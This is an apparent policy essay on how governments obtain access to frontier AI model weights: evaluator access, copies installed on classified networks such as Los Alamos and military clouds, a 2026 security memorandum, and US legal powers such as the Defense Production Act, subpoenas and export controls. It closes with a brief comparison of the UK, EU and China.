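A government that wants to examine a model early can ask the company for the weights or place evaluators inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) argued for evaluators inside the companies as one of his principles for AI legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises the principle as "Embedded Evaluators With Employee-Like Access". Amodei also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would allow time for scrutiny soon after training, when outside checks are now weakest.

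Employee-level access would probably not include a copy of the model, since most staff at an AI company use its internal models through the company's own systems and do not need to download the weights. The evaluators also might not work for the government. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for qualified independent evaluators, with governments and industry setting standards for them and ensuring they are funded. If the evaluators came from private organisations, the government might learn only what they chose or were required to report.

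There are good arguments for sending the weights instead. An agency with its own copy knows that the company has not switched models during testing. It can run as many tests as its hardware allows, and it can train the model further to find out what a thief could turn it into. Most importantly, it can keep its questions secret. The NSA's classified tests may reveal which weaknesses the agency knows about, and a company that hosts the model could read the questions in its logs. This is the strongest technical reason to think that the order might lead to copies on government networks. It is not decisive, because the company could host the model in a facility cleared for secret work, or the two sides could use a sealed enclave like the one Singapore's institute used with Google.

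The main argument against giving the government a copy is the risk of theft. Anthropic describes weights as valuable targets for "well-resourced state actors", and each new copy gives them another place to attack. The Congressional Research Service similarly warns that, under the order, sensitive details about models could make federal systems more attractive to attackers. A copy also goes out of date quickly in the weeks after training, when the developer is still changing the model. An agency would need a new file after each change, whereas an evaluator working at the company can use the same version as the staff. Evaluators there can also ask engineers about odd behaviour, which is hard to do from a classified network.

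However, on-site evaluators depend on the company. Unless the law gives them a right to more, they see only the systems it chooses to show them, and it can make their work difficult without openly refusing anything. Anthropic also has an interest in an arrangement that lets it keep its most valuable files on its own systems. Even so, except for classified testing, trained evaluators working inside the company with legal backing would probably learn more about a new model's dangers in its first weeks than an agency would from its own copy.

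So far the administration has relied on the companies to arrange their own audits. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary commitment (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Under the accord, each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them and an outside auditor, all reporting to a committee of its own board. On 3 December the White House said that the companies had agreed to set up the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The auditors may see new models before the NSA does, but they report to the company, and the accord does not give the government a copy of any model.

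## Copies installed on classified government networks

Government testers can use a model while its weights stay with the developer, but an analyst on a classified network can't, because the network has no connection to the developer's servers. The analyst's questions may contain secrets, and a one-way link that brings files in cannot carry questions out. Having a security officer check each question, take it to an outside terminal and bring back the answer would be too slow for a conversation, let alone for an AI agent that makes hundreds of requests during one task. A useful model on a classified network therefore needs a copy of its weights inside the network.

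Both developers and agencies have publicly confirmed that copies of frontier models are installed on classified government networks. They have said much less about who can duplicate the files and how old the models were when they were installed.

### Who holds the copy

An agency may be unable to copy a model on its own classified network. US spy agencies mostly use AI on networks that AWS runs. On Bedrock, its commercial service for renting models, AWS keeps each developer's models in accounts that only its own staff operate. Customers send prompts and get answers but never see the weights, and the developers can't get into the accounts either. If AWS does the same on its classified networks, an official who wanted the weights would have to persuade AWS to break its agreement with the developer.

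If an agency runs its own machines, its administrators can usually read any file on the disks, so they can copy the weights unless the developer has encrypted them and kept control of the key.

A developer can also send its own cleared staff to run the model or help with it. They can watch how the agency uses the model and raise objections, but the government grants their clearances and controls access to the site. In a dispute with the company, the government could bar the staff and keep the machines. Encryption might then be the only thing stopping the agency from copying the model.

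### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

The best-documented copy is at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's latest reasoning models on a supercomputer called Venado. It would then move Venado to a classified network and share it with two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), OpenAI promised "o1 or another o-series model". The laboratory received o3.

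Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, published in April 2026, reports that someone from OpenAI, accompanied by armed security, brought the weights to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases in May 2025. Vox's reporter toured the laboratory in January 2026 and interviewed several of its managers, but did not attribute the briefcase story to any of them. The announcements by OpenAI and the laboratory do not mention it. The article is also unreliable on technical details, calling the model "ChatGPT 03" and describing weights as parameters for processing training data.

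The story is still probably true in outline. Venado had no connection to the wider internet, so somebody had to bring the file in, and carrying drives by hand is the obvious way. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, confirmed at a public event in December 2025 that the company had installed one of its frontier models on Venado (OpenAI, *Using AI to Fast-Track Scientific Breakthroughs*, 2025).

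At first, scientists used the model for a wide range of research. Vox says Venado moved to the secure network in August 2025, while Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote on 28 August only that the move had happened "earlier this year". If Vox has the order of events right, the laboratory took OpenAI's weights onto a classified network by moving the computer that held them, without needing a second delivery. The move also cut off some research projects that had been using the machine.

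OpenAI released o3 to the public on 16 April 2025. A delivery in May would have come 15 to 45 days later. The laboratory announced 134 days after the release that o3 was running on the classified network, though the model may have started running there earlier.

The wait since training was longer. OpenAI demonstrated a version of o3 on 20 December 2024, at least 132 days before the delivery, though it kept working on the model until the release. So Los Alamos received a recent model, but one that the public could already use and that had existed in a working version for months. When the laboratory described o3 as OpenAI's "latest" reasoning model in late August, GPT-5 had been available for three weeks. OpenAI may have replaced the copy since, but Weil did not name the model in December, when the company was up to GPT-5.2.

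Weil described Venado as a supercomputer "that the National Labs operate"; OpenAI does not run it. Los Alamos belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, and the company Triad National Security manages it under contract. OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, and advice from its researchers with security clearances. These commitments give OpenAI a say in how scientists use the model, but not technical control.

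This is formally level 4 access, because a contractor runs the copy. But Triad exists to run the laboratory, so it is much closer to being part of the government than a cloud company with thousands of other customers. Venado's administrators could probably copy the weights unless OpenAI encrypted them and kept the key. They could also easily run a second copy, since Venado has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper processors and about a dozen processors of that generation can hold a trillion-parameter model. Los Alamos is therefore the most likely known case of level 5 access to a closed American model, although no public source gives the terms on copying.

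### Claude on military networks

Claude reached classified networks through other companies. In November 2024, the software company Palantir announced with Anthropic and AWS that defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude 3 and 3.5 models on Palantir's platform, in a part of AWS approved for secret data. The first Claude 3.5 model had come out on 20 June, about 20 weeks earlier.

When Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models in June 2025, it said that national security agencies were already using them. This is the clearest public case of a US agency getting a closed model before the public knew about it, but Anthropic made the models for the government and did not offer them to anyone else. It may have adapted them from models already on sale, in which case the agencies got special features early but no lead in general ability.

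Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) gives the fullest description of how Claude runs on military networks. The company filed it on 22 April with the federal appeals court in Washington, in its challenge to the Department of War's supply-chain designation. The court had asked both sides to address how Claude operates after deployment, because the department feared that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a military operation.

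Anthropic answered that once a model is inside a secure government enclave, the company cannot access it, change it or shut it down, and that there is "no back door or remote kill switch". The company also cannot see how the department uses Claude or operate any of the monitoring programs that run alongside it. It can influence a model only before the department starts using it.

The government also tests each model before installing it. Anthropic described "a rigorous and multilayered testing, evaluation, and approval process" in which officials can examine any aspect of the model's behaviour. So some government staff work with each Claude Gov model before ordinary military users do. The testing adds to the delay between the end of a model's training and its installation on a classified network.

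Anthropic had an obvious interest in appearing powerless, since its case depended on showing that it could not sabotage the military. The government disputed its account. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War who led the contract negotiations, submitted a declaration that listed ways Anthropic could affect its models before and after delivery, and referred to Anthropic engineers with security clearances. Anthropic replied that these engineers could reach a deployed model only if the department let them in, and would then work under its supervision. According to Anthropic's brief, the federal court in California hearing the parallel case had pointed out in March that Michael did not explain in an earlier memorandum why the department thought Anthropic could control Claude after delivery. Anthropic would also be taking a serious risk if it lied to an appeals court about something the government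 could check on its own computers.

This evidence shows that Anthropic has lost control of these copies, but not that the department can duplicate them. Every statement in the brief would still be true if only a cloud contractor could open the account holding the weights, because Amazon's commercial service also locks out model developers. Anthropic delivers its models to the department through partner platforms, which suggests that a contractor usually runs the machines.

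The department's behaviour during the dispute also fits level 4 better than level 5. When Secretary Hegseth ordered the department to drop Anthropic in February 2026, he also required the company to keep providing its services for up to six months. The department would have had less need for that requirement if it could copy and run Claude by itself. This is modest evidence, because it might still have wanted legal cover or support from the company's engineers. Level 4 is most likely for most of the department's Claude models, but level 5 is possible wherever its own staff administer the hardware.

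The dispute also exposed a problem with getting copies back. A memorandum of 6 March gave all the department's components 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic cannot see into the systems, so it would have had no way to confirm whether the components had deleted every copy.

Such a copy would soon be out of date. At the appeals court hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). He argued that the court should therefore also consider the model the military would need next.

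### The NSA and Mythos

Some NSA analysts lost access to Mythos 5 in June 2026, which suggests that they had no copy of their own. If Anthropic had installed the model at the NSA in the way it described to the appeals court, the company could not have switched it off.

However, the government imposed the restriction and could also have told a cloud contractor or its own administrators to stop running the model. A copy on a classified network could have gone out of use that way without any action by Anthropic. The episode does show that these analysts had no copy they were free to run on their own authority.

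It shows even less about the rest of the agency, because Defense One reported only that parts of the NSA lost access. The NSA could also give a small technical group a copy without telling most of its analysts.

There is some evidence that an earlier version of Mythos was running inside a classified network. Officials said in May that the White House had let the NSA keep using Mythos partly because it could run on older chips. The age of the NSA's chips would not matter if the model were running on Anthropic's servers. By August the agency was using Mythos to study foreign networks, and it would be very reluctant to send details of those networks to a company's computers.

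The most plausible account is that the NSA had an early version of Mythos on its own systems, probably at level 4, and accessed Mythos 5 through Anthropic's early-access programme. This account relies on anonymous officials and an inference about chips, so it could easily be wrong. If it is right, Mythos is the closest known case to a government receiving a copy right after training, although Anthropic's own staff used the model first. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and kept it from general release, so an installation by the end of May would have come within eight weeks of the announcement. The agency would then have had a copy of one of the most capable models in the world while most companies could not buy an account.

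### OpenAI, Google and xAI

OpenAI made an agreement for classified military work when Anthropic's relations with the Pentagon broke down in early 2026. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says that deployment is limited to the cloud and excludes "the edge", meaning equipment in the field such as drones or vehicles. OpenAI also decides how to run its safety stack, the technical safeguards around the model. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers stay involved.

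With Claude Gov, Anthropic relied on contract terms that it had no technical means to enforce, whereas OpenAI says its own safeguards will keep running inside the classified system. The weights still have to be on the government's side of the air gap, so this is level 4, but the developer is much more involved. The cloud-only rule also limits the number of places that hold a copy, and it avoids the risk of an enemy capturing a vehicle with a model on board.

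OpenAI also wrote that it had originally held back from a contract for classified deployment because its safeguards were not ready. It presumably meant military operations and not research at the weapons laboratories, where o3 had been running on a classified supercomputer since the previous summer. Even after the agreement, the spy agencies still could not run OpenAI's newest models on their classified cloud in May because it lacked suitable chips.

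Much less is publicly known about Google and xAI. Google sells a version of its cloud that runs Gemini in a customer's own data centre with no internet connection. The weights must be in the building, but Google designed the product for Nvidia chips with protected memory, which can keep a model unreadable to the people who own the machine. A government customer could therefore have Gemini on its premises without being able to copy it. xAI reportedly agreed in February 2026 to let the military use its Grok models on classified systems. That permission does not establish that anyone has installed a Grok model, or which version they installed.

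The table lists the installations supported by reasonable public evidence. Lag is measured from the first release outside the developer, and the access levels are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Model | Network | Who runs the copy | Access level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Venado, Los Alamos | The laboratory, under its managing contractor | 4, possibly 5 | 15–45 days to delivery; at most 134 days to classified use |
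| Claude 3 and 3.5 | Secret-level AWS cloud, through Palantir | Contractors | 4 | About 20 weeks for the first Claude 3.5 model |
| Claude Gov | Classified military and intelligence networks | Partner platforms; perhaps the department in places | 4, possibly 5 | In government use before the public announcement |
| An early version of Mythos | NSA network (inferred) | Unknown | Probably 4 | Under 8 weeks, if installed by the end of May 2026 |
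| OpenAI models for the Department of War | Classified cloud | Cloud operator, with cleared OpenAI staff | 4 | Unknown |

The ordinary commercial models in the table reached classified networks weeks or months after release. The two possible exceptions are a special government edition and a model with unusual hacking ability, the models one would most expect an intelligence agency to get early.

### What NSPM-11 asks for

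On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. Several provisions of the memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), give agencies a reason to want model copies they control, although it does not contain the word "weights".

The strongest pressure comes from a rule that agencies must ensure no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that military personnel depend on. They must also ensure that no one can materially modify the system without the government's knowledge and approval. Taken literally, this rules out a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can turn it off. Claude Gov meets the requirement with respect to Anthropic, but a cloud contractor is also a company and could turn the model off.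 On the most literal reading, only a model on machines that the government runs itself would qualify, which comes close to requiring level 5.

The White House almost certainly did not mean to go that far. Agencies may meet the rule "through contractual clauses or other means", so a binding promise not to interfere can be enough even if the vendor could technically break it. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), summarises the rule as a ban on disabling, degrading or modifying a system "without prior approval". That version would also allow OpenAI's safeguards on classified systems, as long as the government had approved them. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects officials to turn the memorandum's principles into contract requirements (*National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement*, 2026).

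Contracts could achieve most of the rule's purpose. An agency could require a developer to leave an installed model running for a fixed period, give long notice before withdrawing it and submit every change for approval. Under an escrow agreement, which is common for business software, a neutral third party would also keep a copy of the weights and release it to the agency only if the developer went bankrupt or stopped providing the service.

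Contracts offer the least protection in an emergency. If a company broke its contract during a war, a court might award damages a year later, too late for anyone who needed the model that week. Trump also wrote that he wanted a supply chain "that cannot be severed in times of conflict", and holding a copy serves that purpose much better than a contract does. But a copy does not protect an agency's access from the government's own decisions, such as the restriction that took Mythos 5 away from NSA analysts in the same month as the memorandum. And an agency that wanted to stay near the frontier would still need the developer's cooperation to get the next model.

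The memorandum also calls for the most advanced models to be available to national security staff "without delay". It gave agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their purchasing rules so that they could quickly take on models from several vendors. The stated aim was to close the gap between the AI that the public can use and the AI that national security staff have. The White House therefore believed in June 2026 that most national security staff had worse AI than an ordinary paying customer. This is good evidence that agencies don't routinely receive frontier models right after training and put them to wide use. A few specialists could still have received early copies, because the complaint was about the workforce as a whole.

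Another provision could lead to more copying. Within the same 120 days, the intelligence agencies, the Department of War and the Department of Energy were to start "joint AI data and model exchanges" that staff could reach from several separate networks. A model used on two unconnected networks needs a copy on each. An agency that could take a commercial model from one network and install it on another would have level 5 access. But an exchange could also consist of models the agencies had built, or open-weight models that anyone may copy. For closed models, the developers' licences would have to allow the transfer, or the cloud contractor would have to make the second installation.

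The memorandum also has a classified annex, which was due by 3 September. If the administration has told agencies to obtain weights, or to obtain them at a particular stage of development, the instruction could well be in the annex. But the annex's existence is not evidence of such an instruction, because an annex on AI in intelligence work could just as well cover secret uses, foreign targets or the security of particular networks.

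A presidential memorandum gives orders to agencies, not private companies, whatever the annex contains. It puts pressure on companies mainly through government contracts. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, and this applies to subcontractors too. Officials can grant exceptions for up to a year, for instance for testing or urgent operations. A developer that refuses to hand over its model weights could therefore lose its government business. If the developer were willing to accept that loss, the government would need some other legal power to get the weights.

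## Legal powers the US government could use to demand weights

No current federal law plainly entitles an agency to a copy of a closed model's weights. To get one from an unwilling company, officials would have to use a law that Congress wrote for another purpose, such as weapons production, criminal evidence or foreign threats to the economy. Courts routinely order people to hand over things that already exist, such as files, but an order to build or alter a model would be much harder to defend.

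The table covers only an existing weights file.

| Power | Does it reach the file? | What the company could contest | Would the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act: compelled orders | Arguably | Whether it supplies such an item; whether this is really a seizure | Probably only through a lawsuit or leak |
| Defense Production Act: information-gathering | Arguably, for inspection | Whether officials need the weights for the Act's purposes | Probably not |
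| Purchasing terms | Yes, if the company agrees | It can refuse to sign | Rarely in detail |
| Subpoena or search warrant | Yes, as evidence | Relevance, breadth and burden | Often, though perhaps late |
| Foreign-intelligence orders | Poorly | Legal reach, before a secret court | Very unlikely |
| Emergency economic powers | Only with a foreign interest in the property | Whether that interest exists | The emergency, yes; a single order, perhaps not |

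### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for national defence. Under Title I, the government can put its orders ahead of a company's other customers, which it does regularly, including for software. It can also make a company accept a contract, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions the president chooses. According to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), the last two powers are broad but courts have hardly tested them.

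A weights file could count as a material, because the Act's definition covers products and related technical information. The original Act had a separate title for requisitioning property, but Congress let that title expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A developer would argue that an agency cannot revive that power by calling a seizure an allocation. The government could reply that it is buying a copy and leaving the company with the original. A court could reasonably accept either argument.

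The regulations also let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Anthropic and OpenAI would struggle to use this defence for models they have already installed on classified networks. They would have a better case for a model that has just finished training, because they do not yet supply it to anyone. The Act is therefore less useful for obtaining a model right after training than for obtaining an older one.

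Forcing a company to retrain a model would be harder still. The government could point out that the Defense Production Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. The company could cite the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, one of which a magistrate judge in New York rejected. Rozenshtein notes that the FBI relied on a weaker law, the All Writs Act, which fills gaps in court procedure. The Defense Production Act expressly allows compulsion, so the government would have a stronger case.

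Title VII of the Act lets officials demand information and inspect property. Weights are literally information, but officials would have to connect the demand to administering the Act or studying the country's industrial capacity. Those purposes might justify inspecting the weights on the company's machines, but they would be a poor basis for keeping a copy and using it for intelligence work.

Refusing an order can be a crime, so Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order. That works for a dispute over contract terms, which a court can restore later, but it works badly for weights, because a judge who later rules for the company cannot be sure that every copy is gone. A developer would therefore want the restraining order before it sent the weights.

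These powers also keep coming close to expiry. A draft by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) moved the Act's end date from 30 September to 11 December 2026, and the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* lists the Act among the laws the final bill extended. The president signed that bill in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a separate bill that would add five years. If the Act lapses, agencies cannot issue new priority-rated contracts, though the law firm Haynes Boone argued during the 2025 lapse that agencies could still place rated orders under some existing contracts. That lapse ended within about two months.

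### Purchasing terms

An agency can ask for the right to hold and copy a model's weights when it negotiates a contract. Long-standing Pentagon rules favour the seller of commercial software. The department normally takes the same licence as other customers, and it normally can't insist on technical information that the company doesn't give the public. The government gets wider rights in software developed at its own expense, so it is more likely to have copying rights to a special edition of a model that an agency paid for than to a commercial model.

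The government and a company can also agree to different terms. A company that has signed a contract can dispute what a clause means, but trade-secret law won't excuse it from delivering what it promised. Agencies publish notices of many contracts without the technical terms, and a classified contract may not appear in public at all.

### Subpoenas and search warrants

A grand jury can subpoena data, and a search warrant can authorise investigators to copy files. Neither requires the company to be a suspect. If an AI agent broke into somebody's computers, prosecutors could argue that the model's weights were evidence of what the developer had built. They would probably ask for activity logs and internal emails first, because those are much easier to interpret.

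The company could ask a judge to cancel or narrow a subpoena as unreasonable, or to let experts examine the model on the company's own machines (level 3 access). A warrant requires probable cause and a specific description of what investigators may take. Subpoenas and warrants are for gathering evidence about a particular matter, so neither lets the NSA collect each new model and use it.

Courts often seal warrants at first. Grand jury secrecy binds the jurors and prosecutors but usually not the company that receives a subpoena, so the company can tell the public about the subpoena unless a court forbids it.

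### Foreign-intelligence orders

Orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) are much more secret. A special court hears the government's applications in private, and companies must generally keep the orders secret. If one of these laws covered model weights, an agency could collect them for years without the public knowing.

None of the government's surveillance powers fits a demand for model weights well. Section 702 of FISA can require a service provider to give the government the information and help it needs to collect the communications of foreigners abroad. This could reach a foreign spy's conversations with an American chatbot, but the government does not need the model's weights to read them. FISA's physical-search orders require a link between the property and a foreign power or its agent. The FBI can issue national security letters without a judge's approval,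 but these cover only limited records such as customers' names and billing details.

From 2001 until March 2020, the government had a broader power under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let it seek "any tangible things" relevant to certain national security investigations. Officials interpreted "relevant" broadly enough to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The older provision that replaced it covers only a few kinds of business, such as vehicle rental and physical storage.

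The government could still be relying on a secret interpretation of the laws, as it did with phone records. Companies are allowed to publish the number of orders they receive only in broad ranges, so the published figures would not reveal a single order for weights. The absence of public reports is therefore very weak evidence against this route, and the main evidence against it is the wording of the laws.

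### Emergency economic powers

After declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad, the president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. The act allows confiscation only of certain foreign property, and only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United States. The confiscation power therefore doesn't cover an American developer's weights. If officials pointed to the developer's foreign shareholders, the company would answer that shareholders don't own the weights.

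The Act also exempts "informational materials". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that one litigant has argued that the exemption covers an AI model. In 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that President Trump imposed under this Act, so judges are unlikely to welcome another novel use of it. The president has to publish the emergency declaration, but an instruction to one company could stay private.

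### Trade secrets, compensation and free speech

A company could not defeat a valid demand by calling its weights a trade secret. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority, but that protection applies only once the government has the weights. The company would have a stronger objection under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for this purpose. But the usual remedy is money, so a company could win its claim and still be unable to stop the transfer.

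The price would be hard to set. A copy for one secure laboratory might be worth no more than a licence fee, since the company could keep selling the model. If the copy leaked, the company could lose many billions of dollars. The company would want protection against a leak before handing over the file, and a court awarding compensation afterwards might not provide it.

If the president demanded weights without relying on a statute, the company could cite the 1952 steel case, in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. This is the best precedent against such an order, though the government would claim that one of the laws above authorized it.

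The First Amendment gives a company a weaker defense against an order to hand over existing weights than against an order to retrain a model. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that it probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not the weights. The paper cites a case about encryption software in which an appeals court distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine. Weights are closer to the second. An order to deliver them also doesn't stop the company from publishing anything or make it express a view. Forced retraining might make it express a view, if courts treat a developer's choices about a model's values as editorial choices. Rozenshtein considers that question unsettled.

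### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic came closest to a public test of these powers, although the department already had copies of Claude on its networks and was demanding different terms for it. In January, Secretary Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, according to a timeline in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a court opinion.

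Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported the threat on the day of the meeting, citing people familiar with it. Two days later, Anthropic's chief executive confirmed the threat and refused the demand in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that the department wanted safeguards removed, which could mean changing the contract or retraining the model. Neither account mentions a demand for weights. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the threat by 27 February and chosen a supply-chain-risk designation and a government-wide ban instead.

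Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. They were less contradictory as leverage, since each would have made refusing harder and the department needed only one to work.

Hegseth based the designation of 3 March on two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. In a social media post, Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. More than 13 million people had read the post by the time of a hearing that month. S&P Global reported that the government's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the post had no legal effect.

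On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on all but one claim, finding that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The department can therefore keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work, the Associated Press reported (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that dislikes the second decision, analyses both in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

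The appeals judges disagreed about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. The law covers sabotage and other manipulation of a system to "deny" or disrupt its operation. The majority held that motive was irrelevant and that "deny" means declining to allow something. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with deceptive acts by hostile parties. She wrote that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk by being willing and able to enforce limits the department considers unreasonable.

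That reasoning could matter for weights, although the court did not discuss a demand for them. If a supplier is risky because it can deny service, giving the department its own copy of the model is an obvious way to reduce the risk, and officials could cite the ruling to press for one. But the law only lets them exclude a supplier. If the company still refused, excluding it would leave the department without the company's model, so the threat would be credible only if the department could use a competitor's.

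The ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

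### The June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict access to Anthropic's two newest models. Its letter required a licence before any foreigner could have access, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government did not take the models, and the letter did not require Anthropic to give the government a copy.

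Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the directive's two legal grounds: a power to set interim controls on emerging technology, and a rule about foreign military intelligence, which the department stretched to cover every foreigner in the world. For years, the department had told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the directive exceeded the department's authority.

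The legal basis would have been firmer if the department had restricted only the weights. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls weights "the cleanest fit" for export controls, because they are the technology itself, whereas a user sees only the model's answers. But this would justify only a ban on sending the weights abroad or giving them to foreigners. Export officials have no general power to collect the products they regulate, though they can demand records to enforce their rules and might try to make an inspection or a copy of the weights a condition of a licence.

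The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the Mythos 5 restriction, according to Tech Policy Press. He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June (Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)).

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government had not published its order. The public found out because Anthropic announced it and millions of people lost access to the models. Bloomberg published the letter four days later. A private demand for a copy of the weights would not interrupt anyone's service, so if the company complied quietly, outsiders would have no similar clue.

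### What pressure can get from a volunteer

Export controls can also pressure companies that are formally free to refuse a request, such as those in the voluntary testing scheme under Executive Order 14409. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reported that sources told CNBC in July that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of early partners. A White House official told CNBC that participation was voluntary and that the government did not approve releases.

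This pressure is known to have delayed launches and restricted customer lists. It could plausibly also produce earlier testing, a version with fewer safeguards, or even a copy of the weights. Giving the NSA one encrypted copy might cost a developer less than losing 18 days of sales, and a company that agreed would have little to contest in court. Compensation claims in particular are much weaker when the owner willingly trades the property for something.

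The government apparently did not ask for model weights when it had the most leverage. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix a weakness in Fable's safeguards or withdraw the model. Anthropic disputed how serious the weakness was, but neither side mentioned a request for weights. A developer would also have a commercial reason to resist, because foreign customers might leave if they learned that a US spy agency held a copy of the model.

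### Duties to report and duties to deliver

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the information power in Title VII of the Defense Production Act to require developers of very large models to report who owned and possessed the weights and how they protected them. Developers also had to report on training plans and safety tests, but the order did not require anyone to send the government a model. The reports, which were not public, could have shown federal officials where copies were. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

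California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is also a reporting law. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, including how they secure unreleased weights, and to report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also send the office summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The office therefore gets some information about models before release, but the law gives it no right to obtain the weights.

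The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would go much further. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in September 2025 to create a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations would have to give the department, on request, any materials the programme needed, expressly including model weights, code and training data. A company that didn't comply could not deploy its model, and violations would carry penalties of at least $1 million a day.

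The bill would require developers to deliver weights, but only when the department asks. Its definition of a developer includes a company that has begun a training run, so officials would not have to wait for a release and could probably request weights the day training ended. A developer could still argue that taking the weights without payment is unconstitutional. In 2015, the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not take part of farmers' raisin crops without payment as a condition of letting them sell the rest. Congress could answer that objection by paying for the copies.

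The bill has not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Two bills from 2026, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, have not become law either. The Center for American Progress describes them as early attempts to set rules for frontier models. On 29 September, opponents blocked a separate bill that would have created a government review of new models. A law that let the government block a release would not by itself give it a copy of the model. The law would also need a clause requiring delivery of a copy, like Hawley and Blumenthal's.

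## How the UK, the EU and China get access

The EU has come closer than the US to putting such a clause into law. Since August 2026, European officials who evaluate a model have been able to ask its developer for access to the weights, though nobody has publicly reported such a request. Britain has no comparable law and depends on developers' consent. China tests AI services before their public launch, and its government could probably use security laws to obtain the weights of any model trained there.

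| | Legal basis | Access on record | Most the law might support | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None; voluntary agreements | Level 2 | – | Before release, at times chosen by the developer |
| EU | AI Act and its 2026 implementing rules | Written information | Level 3, arguably level 5 | Early notice of large models; evaluations case by case |
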